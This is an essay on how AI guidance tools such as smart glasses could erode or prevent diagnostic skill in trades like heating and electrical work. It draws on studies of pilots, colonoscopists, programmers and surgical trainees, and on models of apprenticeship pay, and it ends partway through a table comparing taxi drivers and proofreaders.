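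How well someone first learned a skill should affect how much of it they keep. Driskell and colleagues found in 1992 that people remembered more if they had kept practising after they became proficient. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this, but 87% of the studies they reviewed didn't report enough detail to check.

Skill loss also depends on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. This is a bad sign for diagnosis, a mental task that Tatel and Ackerman's figures mostly leave out because they cover physical skills.

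Even occasional use seems to help. In Tatel's analysis, people who had a few chances to perform the task during the gap lost less accuracy each month. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which is most of the average monthly loss. But the comparison is between different studies, so something other than practice may explain part of the difference.

People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In 1906 a psychologist named Swift described practising typing for 50 days, stopping for more than two years and then relearning it. He and other early experimenters had got worse, but they needed less time to recover than they had needed to learn. An engineer might therefore regain a lost skill after a few refresher sessions, but that doesn't protect a household exposed to carbon monoxide before the engineer has retrained.

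### Pilots without their computers

In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different systems switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience.

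One of the systems was the flight director, which calculates how the pilot should move the controls and shows this on a display. A pilot who follows it by hand is much like a tradesperson who follows instructions on smart glasses.

The pilots could still fly by hand. As they approached the airport area without the autopilot or the flight director, they strayed from 2% of their assigned courses, 10% of altitudes and 15% of speeds. With full automation the figures were 0%, 2% and 8%, and the differences could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with everything switched off, so the group had kept its skill with very little practice.

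Navigation went much worse. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft and automatically moves on to each new step of the route. The pilots had to use older radio equipment, and all but one could still tune it correctly. But four failed to set the final course towards the runway, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then forgot to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers counted.

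The researchers also planted faults in the instruments and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified them.

| Fault | Pilots who noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Flew off course or close to a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% (wrong altitude) |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% (wrong heading) |
| Wrong airspeed on every instrument | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% (close to a stall) |

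Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't compare the faulty instrument with a working one. In the airspeed failure, they had no working instrument to compare it with, and half of them set off the stall warning at least four times.

The experiment doesn't prove that these pilots had lost a skill, because Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots relied on automation and no comparison group that had never used it. Flying to an unfamiliar airport with old equipment may always have been hard. But all 16 pilots said they had trained extensively with that equipment, and none had practised with it recently. The results also match those of Mengelkoch and colleagues, who did test the same people before and after a break.

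Inattention may be part of the problem. The pilots told the researchers they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they followed the flight director by hand, and 7% when they flew without either. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. They may have stopped following what the computer was doing and got out of practice, or they may have been less attentive in general.

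For a heating engineer, AI would take over diagnosis, the kind of work the pilots found hard. An engineer whose glasses identify the faulty part still removes burners and fits gaskets every day, so those skills should stay sharp. But the engineer gets no practice at working out whether the electrode, the gas pressure or the flue is at fault. The loss would be hard to spot, because the engineer would work as quickly and neatly as ever until the glasses gave a wrong diagnosis or stopped working.

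An engineer has some advantages over a pilot. A locked-out boiler stays as it is while the engineer thinks, reads the manual or phones a colleague. The engineer also takes the readings and sees whether the repair worked, so one who wants to follow the system's reasoning has a good opportunity to do so.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation can make people's work harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls run the process and people take over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. By the time someone has to take over, the process is probably behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual. But the automation has removed the everyday work that would have kept them in practice.

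Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heating engineer diagnoses 400 faults a year. If AI takes over 95% of them, the engineer still diagnoses 20, or about one every two and a half weeks. If it improves to 99%, the engineer diagnoses four, and those are probably the strangest of the 400. As the system improves, the engineer gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

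Calling in an expert only helps if the expert is still in practice. Bainbridge warned that a supervisor who never does the work won't be able to take over. A large heating firm could avoid this by sending all its hard cases to one expert in the office, an option a sole trader doesn't have. If 20 engineers at the firm each pass on 20 faults a year, the expert gets 400, as many as an engineer used to see. That should preserve the expert's diagnostic skill, though perhaps not the feel for a stripped thread.

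Bainbridge also doubted that written procedures could cover every problem, so workers would always have to fill in the gaps. She thought it "ironic to train operators in following instructions" and then depend on their intelligence. She pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. Later generations would not have those skills, and an apprentice would face the same problem.

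Her argument applies less strongly to a boiler than to an aircraft. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping the process is simple and cheap. An engineer who is out of practice can usually turn off the gas and wait for help, though this leaves the household without heat for the night.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Lisanne Bainbridge's paper three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies she had described remained. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade. The system did not use AI, but they had still forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

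Not every tool has this effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites pooled analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a student using a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do, just as an electrician using a voltage tester still has to decide what to test. An AI system that names the fault makes that decision for the electrician.

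### Colonoscopy without the AI

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. Four centres in Poland introduced the AI system, which marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, in late 2021. Doctors then used it on some days and not on others. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after.

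Critics object that the two groups of patients differed. Women made up 62% of patients before and 55% after. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this difference should have raised the detection rate, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age. But the groups may have differed in other ways, since it is unclear whether all the later patients went without AI by chance. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

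Another reason for doubt is that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist. A centre with an unusually good three months would probably have dropped back anyway.

The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is nearly the same proportion as the drop in the main measure, but it could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. If the doctors did get worse, they may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

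Forgetting is also an odd explanation, because the doctors kept doing colonoscopies without AI during those three months. A change in how carefully they looked fits the results better. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Zhou mentions another experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor who has picked up that habit may still have the skill, and a reminder to search the whole screen might help more than retraining.

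*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill. Later research on colonoscopy has been more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

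| Phase | Colonoscopies | Share with a polyp of 5 mm or more |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,075 | 28.3% |
| With AI | 1,088 | 26.7% |
| After AI | 1,045 | 27.2% |

The small drop could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows a real fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they had little reason to depend on it. The researchers also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, so they would have missed any decline in finding those. The trial therefore makes a big loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

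*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were best at the start kept improving. The doctors also worked regularly without AI, which may have kept them in practice. An editorial welcoming the result, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, acknowledges that the research team included developers of the AI system.

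*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more than twice as much invasive cancer in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. The patients in those rooms may also have been sicker, even though the researchers had matched the two groups. Either way, the comparison is about how well doctors work with AI and doesn't show whether they have lost the ability to work without it.

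Losing some skill may be acceptable if the tool is nearly always available and works well. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had AI available and fell slightly elsewhere. Doctors at every starting level improved. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, said it was not yet known whether experienced doctors would get worse at finding growths without AI.

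A simple calculation shows how often a tool has to work to make up for lost skill:

share of jobs where the tool must work = skill lost / (skill lost + gain from the tool)

Suppose engineers used to fix 90 lockouts out of 100. They now fix 92 with the glasses, but only 80 when the glasses fail. Compared with before, they fix 2 more per 100 when the glasses work and 10 fewer when they don't, so the glasses must work on at least 10/12, or 83%, of calls for customers to be no worse off on average. A beginner who gains more from the glasses would break even at a much lower percentage. The threshold for experienced engineers could be higher than 83%, because the glasses would tend to fail on the hardest calls, such as an old boiler that isn't in the records.

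### Practising without the system

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established way to prevent this kind of skill loss. But other professions have methods for keeping people in practice that a trade could copy.

Bainbridge suggested that plant workers take manual control briefly in every shift. Many airlines let pilots turn off the automation for practice. American rules also limit how long a pilot can go without flying. Casner and colleagues explain that the limit is almost two years for flying alone in good visibility, but only six months for flying by instruments, which is mentally harder.

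A heating engineer or electrician could diagnose one call in ten before looking at the AI's answer. If this took an extra 20 minutes, it would add an average of two minutes per call. The AI could then check the diagnosis before anyone replaced a part, so the customer would face little extra risk. The firm would need to choose the calls at random, or workers would pick the easy ones.

Tatel's finding about occasional use is the best reason to expect this to work, though it comes mainly from physical tasks. Workers probably have to practice the thinking too. Casner and colleagues doubt that hand-flying with the flight director on keeps pilots good at reading their instruments. Similarly, an engineer who takes readings but lets the AI choose every test would get little practice at diagnosis.

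Asking people to supervise the system more closely is cheaper but less promising. Bainbridge cites evidence that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer who has to approve each AI diagnosis may soon do so automatically, but would have to think about the fault if required to give an answer first.

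Simulators let people practise on problems that are too rare or dangerous to learn from on the job. A gas engineer can practise on a training boiler with a planted fault, and an electrician could use a board with a loose connection that fails only under load. Bainbridge thought simple pictures were enough to teach some kinds of fault-finding, but only for faults that are visible while the system is steady. Teaching someone to diagnose an intermittent lockout would need equipment that changes over time.

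Simulator practice doesn't always transfer to new problems. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others on any of the planted faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures. An examiner who always plants a bad electrode would also be testing whether engineers remember the last exam. Workers can't rehearse faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

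Periodic recertification makes people prove that they still have a skill. British gas engineers usually have to pass a reassessment every five years. If people can lose half of what they learned in about a year without practice, a test every five years will mostly detect the loss, not prevent it. Some engineers will practise beforehand, which helps for a while. People can also hold a certificate long after losing the skill. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

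Renewing a Texas electrician's licence each year is evidence of diagnostic skill only if renewal includes a fault-finding test. In either trade, workers would have to take at least part of the test without AI. A regulator could also ask for a record of recent unaided diagnoses in each category of work, much as pilots have to show recent flying.

Employers could check results between tests. Zhou's hospital tracks how often each doctor finds adenomas and helps those with low rates to improve. A heating firm could count how often boilers lock out again after an engineer has repaired them without AI, but it would need many repairs to learn much. If four out of 40 repairs failed, the engineer's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. A firm that rarely lets its engineers work unaided would find out much sooner by testing them on a training boiler.

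## Can apprentices learn a trade while AI tells them what to do?

Apprentices who follow AI instructions can probably learn the handwork of a trade, because they still do it themselves. They are unlikely to learn fault-finding unless the system leaves some of it to them. The best evidence comes from software engineers, who learned less about a new tool when AI could help them use it. AI could also give firms less reason to train people.

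### How an apprentice becomes competent

Apprentices start by running errands and watching others work. Beane's *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* describes a sculptor's apprentice in ancient Athens who collects lumber and brass pins, hauls marble and cleans up. These errands help the master and let the boy see how the others make a statue. A heating apprentice might likewise carry tools and drain radiators while the engineer explains why the gas pressure looks low. The apprentice then does simple parts of the job, makes mistakes that the engineer corrects, and moves on to harder jobs with less supervision.

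An apprentice plumber in the United States usually takes four to five years to learn the trade, with 2,000 hours of paid work a year, according to SmarterArticles' *AI-Rich, Experience-Poor* (2026). The article argues that the facts of plumbing would fit in a textbook and that apprentices need the rest of the time to develop the judgement to apply them. That is plausible, but apprenticeships may also be long because employers want the cheap labour.

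| How apprentices learn | What AI instructions could remove | What they could add |
|---|---|---|
| Watching an engineer | The engineer, if the firm sends the apprentice out alone | Recordings of good repairs to replay |
| Doing simple parts of a job | Looking up codes and settings | An earlier start on real equipment |
| Making mistakes and correcting them | Mistakes that the system prevents | Quick correction of mistakes the camera can see |
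| Taking on harder jobs | Deciding what to test and what the result means | Practice on rare faults from the firm's records |

If AI tells an apprentice to "fit the new gasket first" on every job, it prevents a mistake, but the apprentice never has to remember the step. It is worse if AI also decides what to test, because the apprentice may then never learn to diagnose faults. This "never-skilling" may be harder to put right than skill decay, since an engineer can usually relearn a lost skill quickly, but an apprentice who never had it must start from the beginning.

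### Software engineers and an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic that tested for never-skilling. The participants were 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half could ask for help from an AI assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if they asked.

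Shen and Tamkin gave everyone up to 35 minutes for two tasks and asked them to work as fast as they could. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI.

In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If AI made no difference to learning, a gap this large would arise only about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. But everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

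The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is the part of programming most like diagnosing a faulty boiler. People without AI had run into more errors and solved them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The researchers had not planned to compare types of question, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

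Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check the code or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
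| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people who left the coding or error-fixing to the AI scored about 33% on average. The 12 who used it to understand the code scored about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI. This suggests an apprentice could have AI help and still learn. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. The highest score also comes from just two people.

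Telling learners not to use AI may not stop them. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. A college that asked apprentices to keep their glasses off in the evenings could have the same problem.

### How far coding resembles a trade

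GPT-4o could do the programmers' whole task, but an apprentice following instructions from smart glasses still has to fit the electrode, and so practises the handwork. On their first test without live feedback, novice welders who had trained with it did better than those who had learned from video. The coding result therefore applies more to diagnosis than to hand skill.

Programmers find out about many of their mistakes within seconds because the program crashes. An apprentice working alone might never find out that a gasket leaked. Apprentices therefore learn less from their mistakes than programmers do unless somebody points them out, so a system that could reliably spot mistakes would help apprentices more.

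More than half of the engineers in the trial had been coding for at least seven years. They were more like a qualified heating engineer working on an unfamiliar make of boiler than a school-leaver in the first week. A school-leaver might lose more by relying on AI, because they would know less and be less able to question it, or might gain more from explanations.

The trial lasted about an hour, so it can't show what happens over a four-year apprenticeship. Customer support agents who had followed an AI assistant's suggestions for three months worked faster during its outages, which may mean they had learned from it. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work they previously couldn't do. Some said they had learned new skills with AI, but the survey didn't test what they could do without it.

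*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that practice style differs between cohorts of users in a way consistent with AI help, but its tests don't establish that AI caused the difference. The randomised trial is better evidence of cause. It suggests that never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place, is a serious risk for fault-finding in the trades, but its figure of 15 to 17 points can't be used to estimate the size of the effect there.

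### Surgical trainees who lost their practice

Matt Beane, who teaches technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has studied surgery, where the introduction of robots took practice away from trainees. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons at 13 leading teaching hospitals.

In open surgery, residents (surgeons in training) learned by doing more and more of each operation. An open operation needs several pairs of hands, so the senior surgeon had a reason to involve them. A surgical robot lets one surgeon do most of the procedure from a console, Beane explained in Robohub. Residents could watch, but they had much less to do. "Residents get ten to twenty times less practice," he told UC Santa Barbara.

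A minority became competent anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. They specialised in robotic surgery early and got less general training as a result. They rehearsed with simulators and recordings of operations. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital rules and professional norms called for more. Patients would have good reason to object to being operated on this way, and shadow learning left most trainees behind.

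Beane's study was observational and mostly covered urology, so his estimate of lost practice may not hold for every kind of surgery. His explanation is still convincing because the same hospitals trained people successfully in open surgery.

Whether a heating firm would repeat the problem depends on who wears the glasses. If they help an experienced engineer work faster alone, the engineer has less need for an apprentice to look things up or pass tools, and the apprentice loses practice, as the surgeons did. If the apprentice wears them, the apprentice gets plenty of practice at handwork but little at diagnosis. Some apprentices would probably learn by switching the glasses off and guessing. That might be harmless on a dripping tap, but an unsupervised guess about a gas valve could kill someone.

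### How apprentices pay for their training

Even if AI could teach well, somebody would still have to pay for the engineer's time and the apprentice's slow work. The economist Gary Becker identified the problem that firms hesitate to pay for skills a worker can take to a competitor. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that law firms get around this by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, so the trainee earns money for the firm while learning.

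Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens when AI can do an apprentice's simple work. Their apprentice has no savings and can't credibly promise to pay later, so he can pay for training only by working for less than his work is worth. The master teaches slowly to keep him from leaving too soon. As Kim (2026) explains in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, AI then makes beginners less valuable by doing the basic work almost for free, but it also raises the value of training because highly trained people become more productive.

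In a later version of *Training in the Age of AI*, AI's effect on training depends on how much more a fully trained person produces than a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person produces more than about 2.72 times as much (Euler's number, e), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If the difference is smaller, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

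A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained worker produces h a year, training lasts T years, and both sides discount the future at a rate r. The apprentice works unpaid but can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. To make staying worthwhile, the master can raise the apprentice's output after t years to at most:

h × e^(−r(T − t))

The master's total gain, in today's money, is then T × h × e^(−rT). This is greatest when T = 1/r, which has the apprentice start at h/e, or 37% of full output. Let a be the output a novice needs to outperform AI. If h/a is above e, the apprentice already starts above a and the plan needn't change. If h/a is below e, the apprentice has to start at a, which leaves the master less to teach and shortens training to ln(h/a)/r years.

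The table uses invented figures, in thousands a year, and a discount rate of 25%, which makes training last four years before AI.

| | Trained worker (h) | Novice who outperforms AI (a) | Ratio | Training | Firm's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | None | None | 4 years | 147 |
| AI does half as much as a trained worker | 100 | 50 | 2 | 2.8 years | 139 |
| AI does 80% as much | 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 0.9 years | 71 |
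| AI does the same, but trained workers produce more | 150 | 80 | 1.9 | 2.5 years | 201 |

If teaching an apprentice cost the firm 100 in total, the firm would stop training when its gain fell to 71. When trained workers also become more productive, the firm gains more than it did before AI, even though the ratio is still below e. Training is therefore always profitable when the ratio is above e, and may still be profitable when it is lower.

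Kim describes some possible remedies. Apprentices could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, governments could offer grants or loans, and schools could teach enough general principles for a newcomer to be more useful than AI from the start. Lower pay could be hard on apprentices. Only 65.4% of apprentices complete their programmes, according to *Staying the course* (Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite, 2026), a report for the British education charity the Sutton Trust. It lists the low apprentice minimum wage and travel costs among the reasons that poorer apprentices drop out more often.

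### When the simple work is physical

An apprentice electrician can still exchange physical work for training, because software can't carry a boiler upstairs, pull cable through a wall or sweep up afterwards. Garicano and Rayo's problem should therefore reach the trades later than it reaches law firms, where software can review contracts. Software can take over only the part of an apprentice's work that involves looking things up, ordering parts and filling in forms.

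But an apprentice also competes with other people. If glasses let a labourer with no training do most of what a second-year apprentice does, the firm can hire the labourer and teach nothing. In the model, *a* would then be the output of a guided labourer rather than of AI alone. Guided beginners can already assemble ready-made conduit quickly, so *a* could be fairly high for that sort of installation, though it is probably still low for diagnosis in old houses.

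AI could also make a trade qualification less valuable. Apprentices accept four years of low pay partly because a qualified engineer can find faults that others can't. If customers come to trust AI to find those faults, apprentices will have less reason to accept the low pay, even if there is still plenty of physical work. Licensing protects apprenticeships to some extent, because where a licence requires supervised hours, working as a labourer guided by AI doesn't count towards them.

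### Giving the next step or asking for a diagnosis

A firm that trains apprentices could choose between two designs for its glasses. Suppose a boiler shows L2, the code for a failure to ignite. One system diagnoses a faulty electrode and tells the apprentice to remove the burner. The other asks the apprentice what could cause the fault and how to tell the causes apart. When the apprentice suggests the electrode, the system points out that low gas pressure would look the same and asks for a pressure reading with the cooker on. It comments on the apprentice's reasoning before anyone replaces a part, and it gives less help the next time.

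Teachers call temporary help for a learner a scaffold, and fading means removing it as the learner improves. *AI as Teammate* contrasts a human teacher's help, which fades, with AI as a lasting scaffold that the learner gets better at using, and suggests that medical trainees need both. The same division would suit a trade. Nobody benefits from an apprentice memorising every maker's fault codes, so the AI can keep supplying them permanently. Its help with diagnosis should fade, because the apprentice will one day need to recognise when the AI is wrong.

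Experiments give this design some support. Students who used the staged AI tutor in Bastani and colleagues' mathematics experiment later scored about as well as those who had no AI, but no better. Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt found in 1990 that people who practised an arm movement did better a day later if they had received feedback on only half of their attempts, tapering off as practice went on. Later experiments on movement have not always repeated that result, and neither the mathematics study nor the 1990 study involved finding faults in equipment.

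Learners shouldn't decide for themselves when the AI's help ends. *AI as Teammate* cites a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues in which 157 first-year medical students examined simulated patients, and at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. The system could gradually withdraw its help for each type of fault, based on what the apprentice gets right unaided. It would need enough cases to make lucky guessing unlikely, because someone who guesses between two causes has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right, but only about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten.

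Feedback can also teach the wrong thing. *AI as Teammate* describes another experiment, by Teng and colleagues, in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation. Their confidence also stopped matching their accuracy. An engineer would therefore have to review some of the AI's feedback. The system should never withhold a safety warning to see whether the apprentice notices the danger.

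Asking the apprentice for a diagnosis first is slower. If it adds 15 minutes to each of three calls a day, it adds 165 hours over a year of 220 working days. An employer who expects the apprentice to leave after qualifying may prefer the glasses that just name the part. The apprentice might prefer them too, late in the day with calls still to finish. So a college or licensing board may have to require the slower design, or pay for it.

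### Pearson's warning about the trades

Pearson (2026), a British education company, warned in September that new workers in skilled trades, technical jobs and services could become "AI-rich but experience-poor". Its report, *For Every Future*, describes a "triple capability gap" in the judgement to use AI safely, human skills such as communication, and the practical expertise that workers traditionally learned from older colleagues. Pearson thinks AI is changing the work faster than training can adapt, while experienced workers retire.

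*AI Outpaces Training, Leaving Workers Facing a ‘Triple Capability Gap,’ Pearson Says* (Yicai Global, 2026) describes a Pearson survey of trainee industrial machinery mechanics and other new workers. Most expected to use AI at work, but fewer than half were even moderately confident that their training would prepare them for it. Pearson asked about confidence and didn't test skill, so the survey shows that trainees are worried about their courses, but not that AI has stopped anyone from learning a trade.

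Pearson also reports that 98.5% of the 14.3 million yearly openings in these American occupations come from replacing people who leave. That figure supports the warning less than it appears to, because it includes everyone who changes occupation, not only retiring experts, and the occupations extend well beyond the trades. Pearson sells training and assessment, so it stands to gain if colleges and employers accept its argument.

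*AI越强，这双手越贵！* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 上观新闻, lists sensible remedies: mentoring, watching work on site, feedback, simulation and hands-on practice. Art Valentine, who runs Pearson's assessment business, described two ways to examine people: watch how they use AI on a realistic job, or take the AI away and question them in writing or aloud. A heating apprentice needs both, along with a practical test, because someone can explain how to fit a burner without being able to do it.

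### Time to independent competence

A firm could find out whether AI helps its apprentices by measuring how long they take to handle the next level of responsibility without close supervision. Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist, proposes this measure, which he calls "time to independent competence", in CONTRACTOR, a trade magazine for plumbing and heating firms. He argues that if AI saves hundreds of hours of paperwork but new technicians need six more months before a firm can trust them, the cost has only moved to repeat visits and supervision.

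Tsipursky would have the AI suggest a series of tests for a faulty heating system. The apprentice would then check them against the equipment, explain whether each reading fits the suggested diagnosis, and give a qualified technician a recommendation. This requires more thought than following steps, though an apprentice who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

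Measuring how long apprentices take to become independent requires a stricter definition of "independent". An apprentice wearing smart glasses that display AI instructions might work without a supervisor after three months and still be unable to find a fault alone. The firm would record very fast progress, even though the apprentice had only learned to follow instructions. To detect never-skilling, in which apprentices never acquire the skill at all, the firm would have to measure the time until the apprentice passes an unassisted test.

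Apprentices who leave can also distort the result. Suppose a firm trains ten apprentices with glasses and ten without. With glasses, six become competent in 24 months and four quit. Without them, eight become competent in 30 months and two quit. Those who finish with glasses do so six months sooner, but the firm gets two fewer competent engineers. It should therefore report the share of all starters who pass the unassisted test by a fixed date, as well as how long they took.

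## What would happen to pay, entry and control in the trades?

If AI took over the hardest part of a trade, such as finding faults, more people could do the remaining work, and pay would probably fall relative to other jobs. If it took over simpler parts, such as quotes and invoices, qualified workers would probably earn more and fewer people could enter the trade. Licensing could delay the entry of less skilled workers and the fall in pay. But London's taxi drivers kept the exclusive rights that came with their licence and still lost much of their trade to drivers using satellite navigation.

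### Expert and simple tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) model what happens when machines take over some of a job's tasks. They assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, and that each worker has to do every task the machine doesn't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the job.

A plumber diagnoses leaks, but also estimates costs, orders parts and books appointments. If AI does the diagnosis, people who couldn't have done it themselves can become plumbers, which pushes pay down. If AI books the appointments instead, the trade is no easier to enter, and each plumber spends more of the day on work that few others can do. This reasoning assumes that one worker does every task, which is the reverse of Babbage's principle but suits household repairs, where sending a second person usually costs too much.

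Two kinds of American clerk illustrate the model. Software took over much of accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018 their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost harder tasks, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

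Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations. They needed a measure of expertise that didn't rely on pay or education, so they used the words in official job descriptions. A task counts as more expert if its description uses words that are rare in general reading and appear in only a few subjects, such as "conduit". They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using software that matches sentences by meaning, to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained.

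Suppose an occupation has ten tasks with an average expertise score of 5. Losing two tasks that score 9 lowers the average to 4, while losing two that score 1 raises it to 6. Both changes remove a fifth of the tasks, but the model predicts lower pay in the first case and higher pay in the second. The table shows the outcomes predicted from such changes across the 303 occupations, relative to other jobs.

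| Change in an occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | 1.8% higher | 5.1% lower |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | 3.3% higher | 14% higher |

Electricians scored 0.91 standard deviations above the average occupation for expertise, and carpenters scored almost exactly the average. If AI made an electrician's work no more expert than a carpenter's, these estimates imply that electricians' pay would fall by about 15% relative to other jobs. This is a rough guide at best, because the average expertise of construction workers and mechanics hardly changed between 1977 and 2018, so the data offer little evidence of what happens when a trade loses that much.

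Occupations might also have lost expert tasks for reasons that would have lowered pay anyway. To address this, Autor and Thompson worked out how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977, the kind that computers later took over. Relative pay fell in occupations that stood to lose expertise and rose in those that stood to gain it. This makes it more likely that the change in expertise caused the change in pay.

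The measure's main weakness for the trades is that it scores the words used to describe work rather than the manual skill it requires. Carpentry takes years to learn, but people can describe much of it in ordinary words. Dental assistants, by contrast, scored well above computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much. If AI took over diagnosis but left a difficult manual task, the measure could show a large loss of expertise even though few newcomers could do the job.

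*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites early evidence on AI and pay from a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job advertisements in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, wages rose more in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks, as the model predicts. But the effect was small, and ChatGPT can't view a boiler through a camera in a worker's glasses.

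### Taxi drivers and proofreaders

Autor and Thompson (2026) contrast American taxi drivers with proofreaders in *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as their paper. Navigation apps took over the expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the way, while software took over the simple part of proofreading, catching misprints. The table shows changes since 1980.

| | By 2000 | By 2018 |
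|---|---|---|
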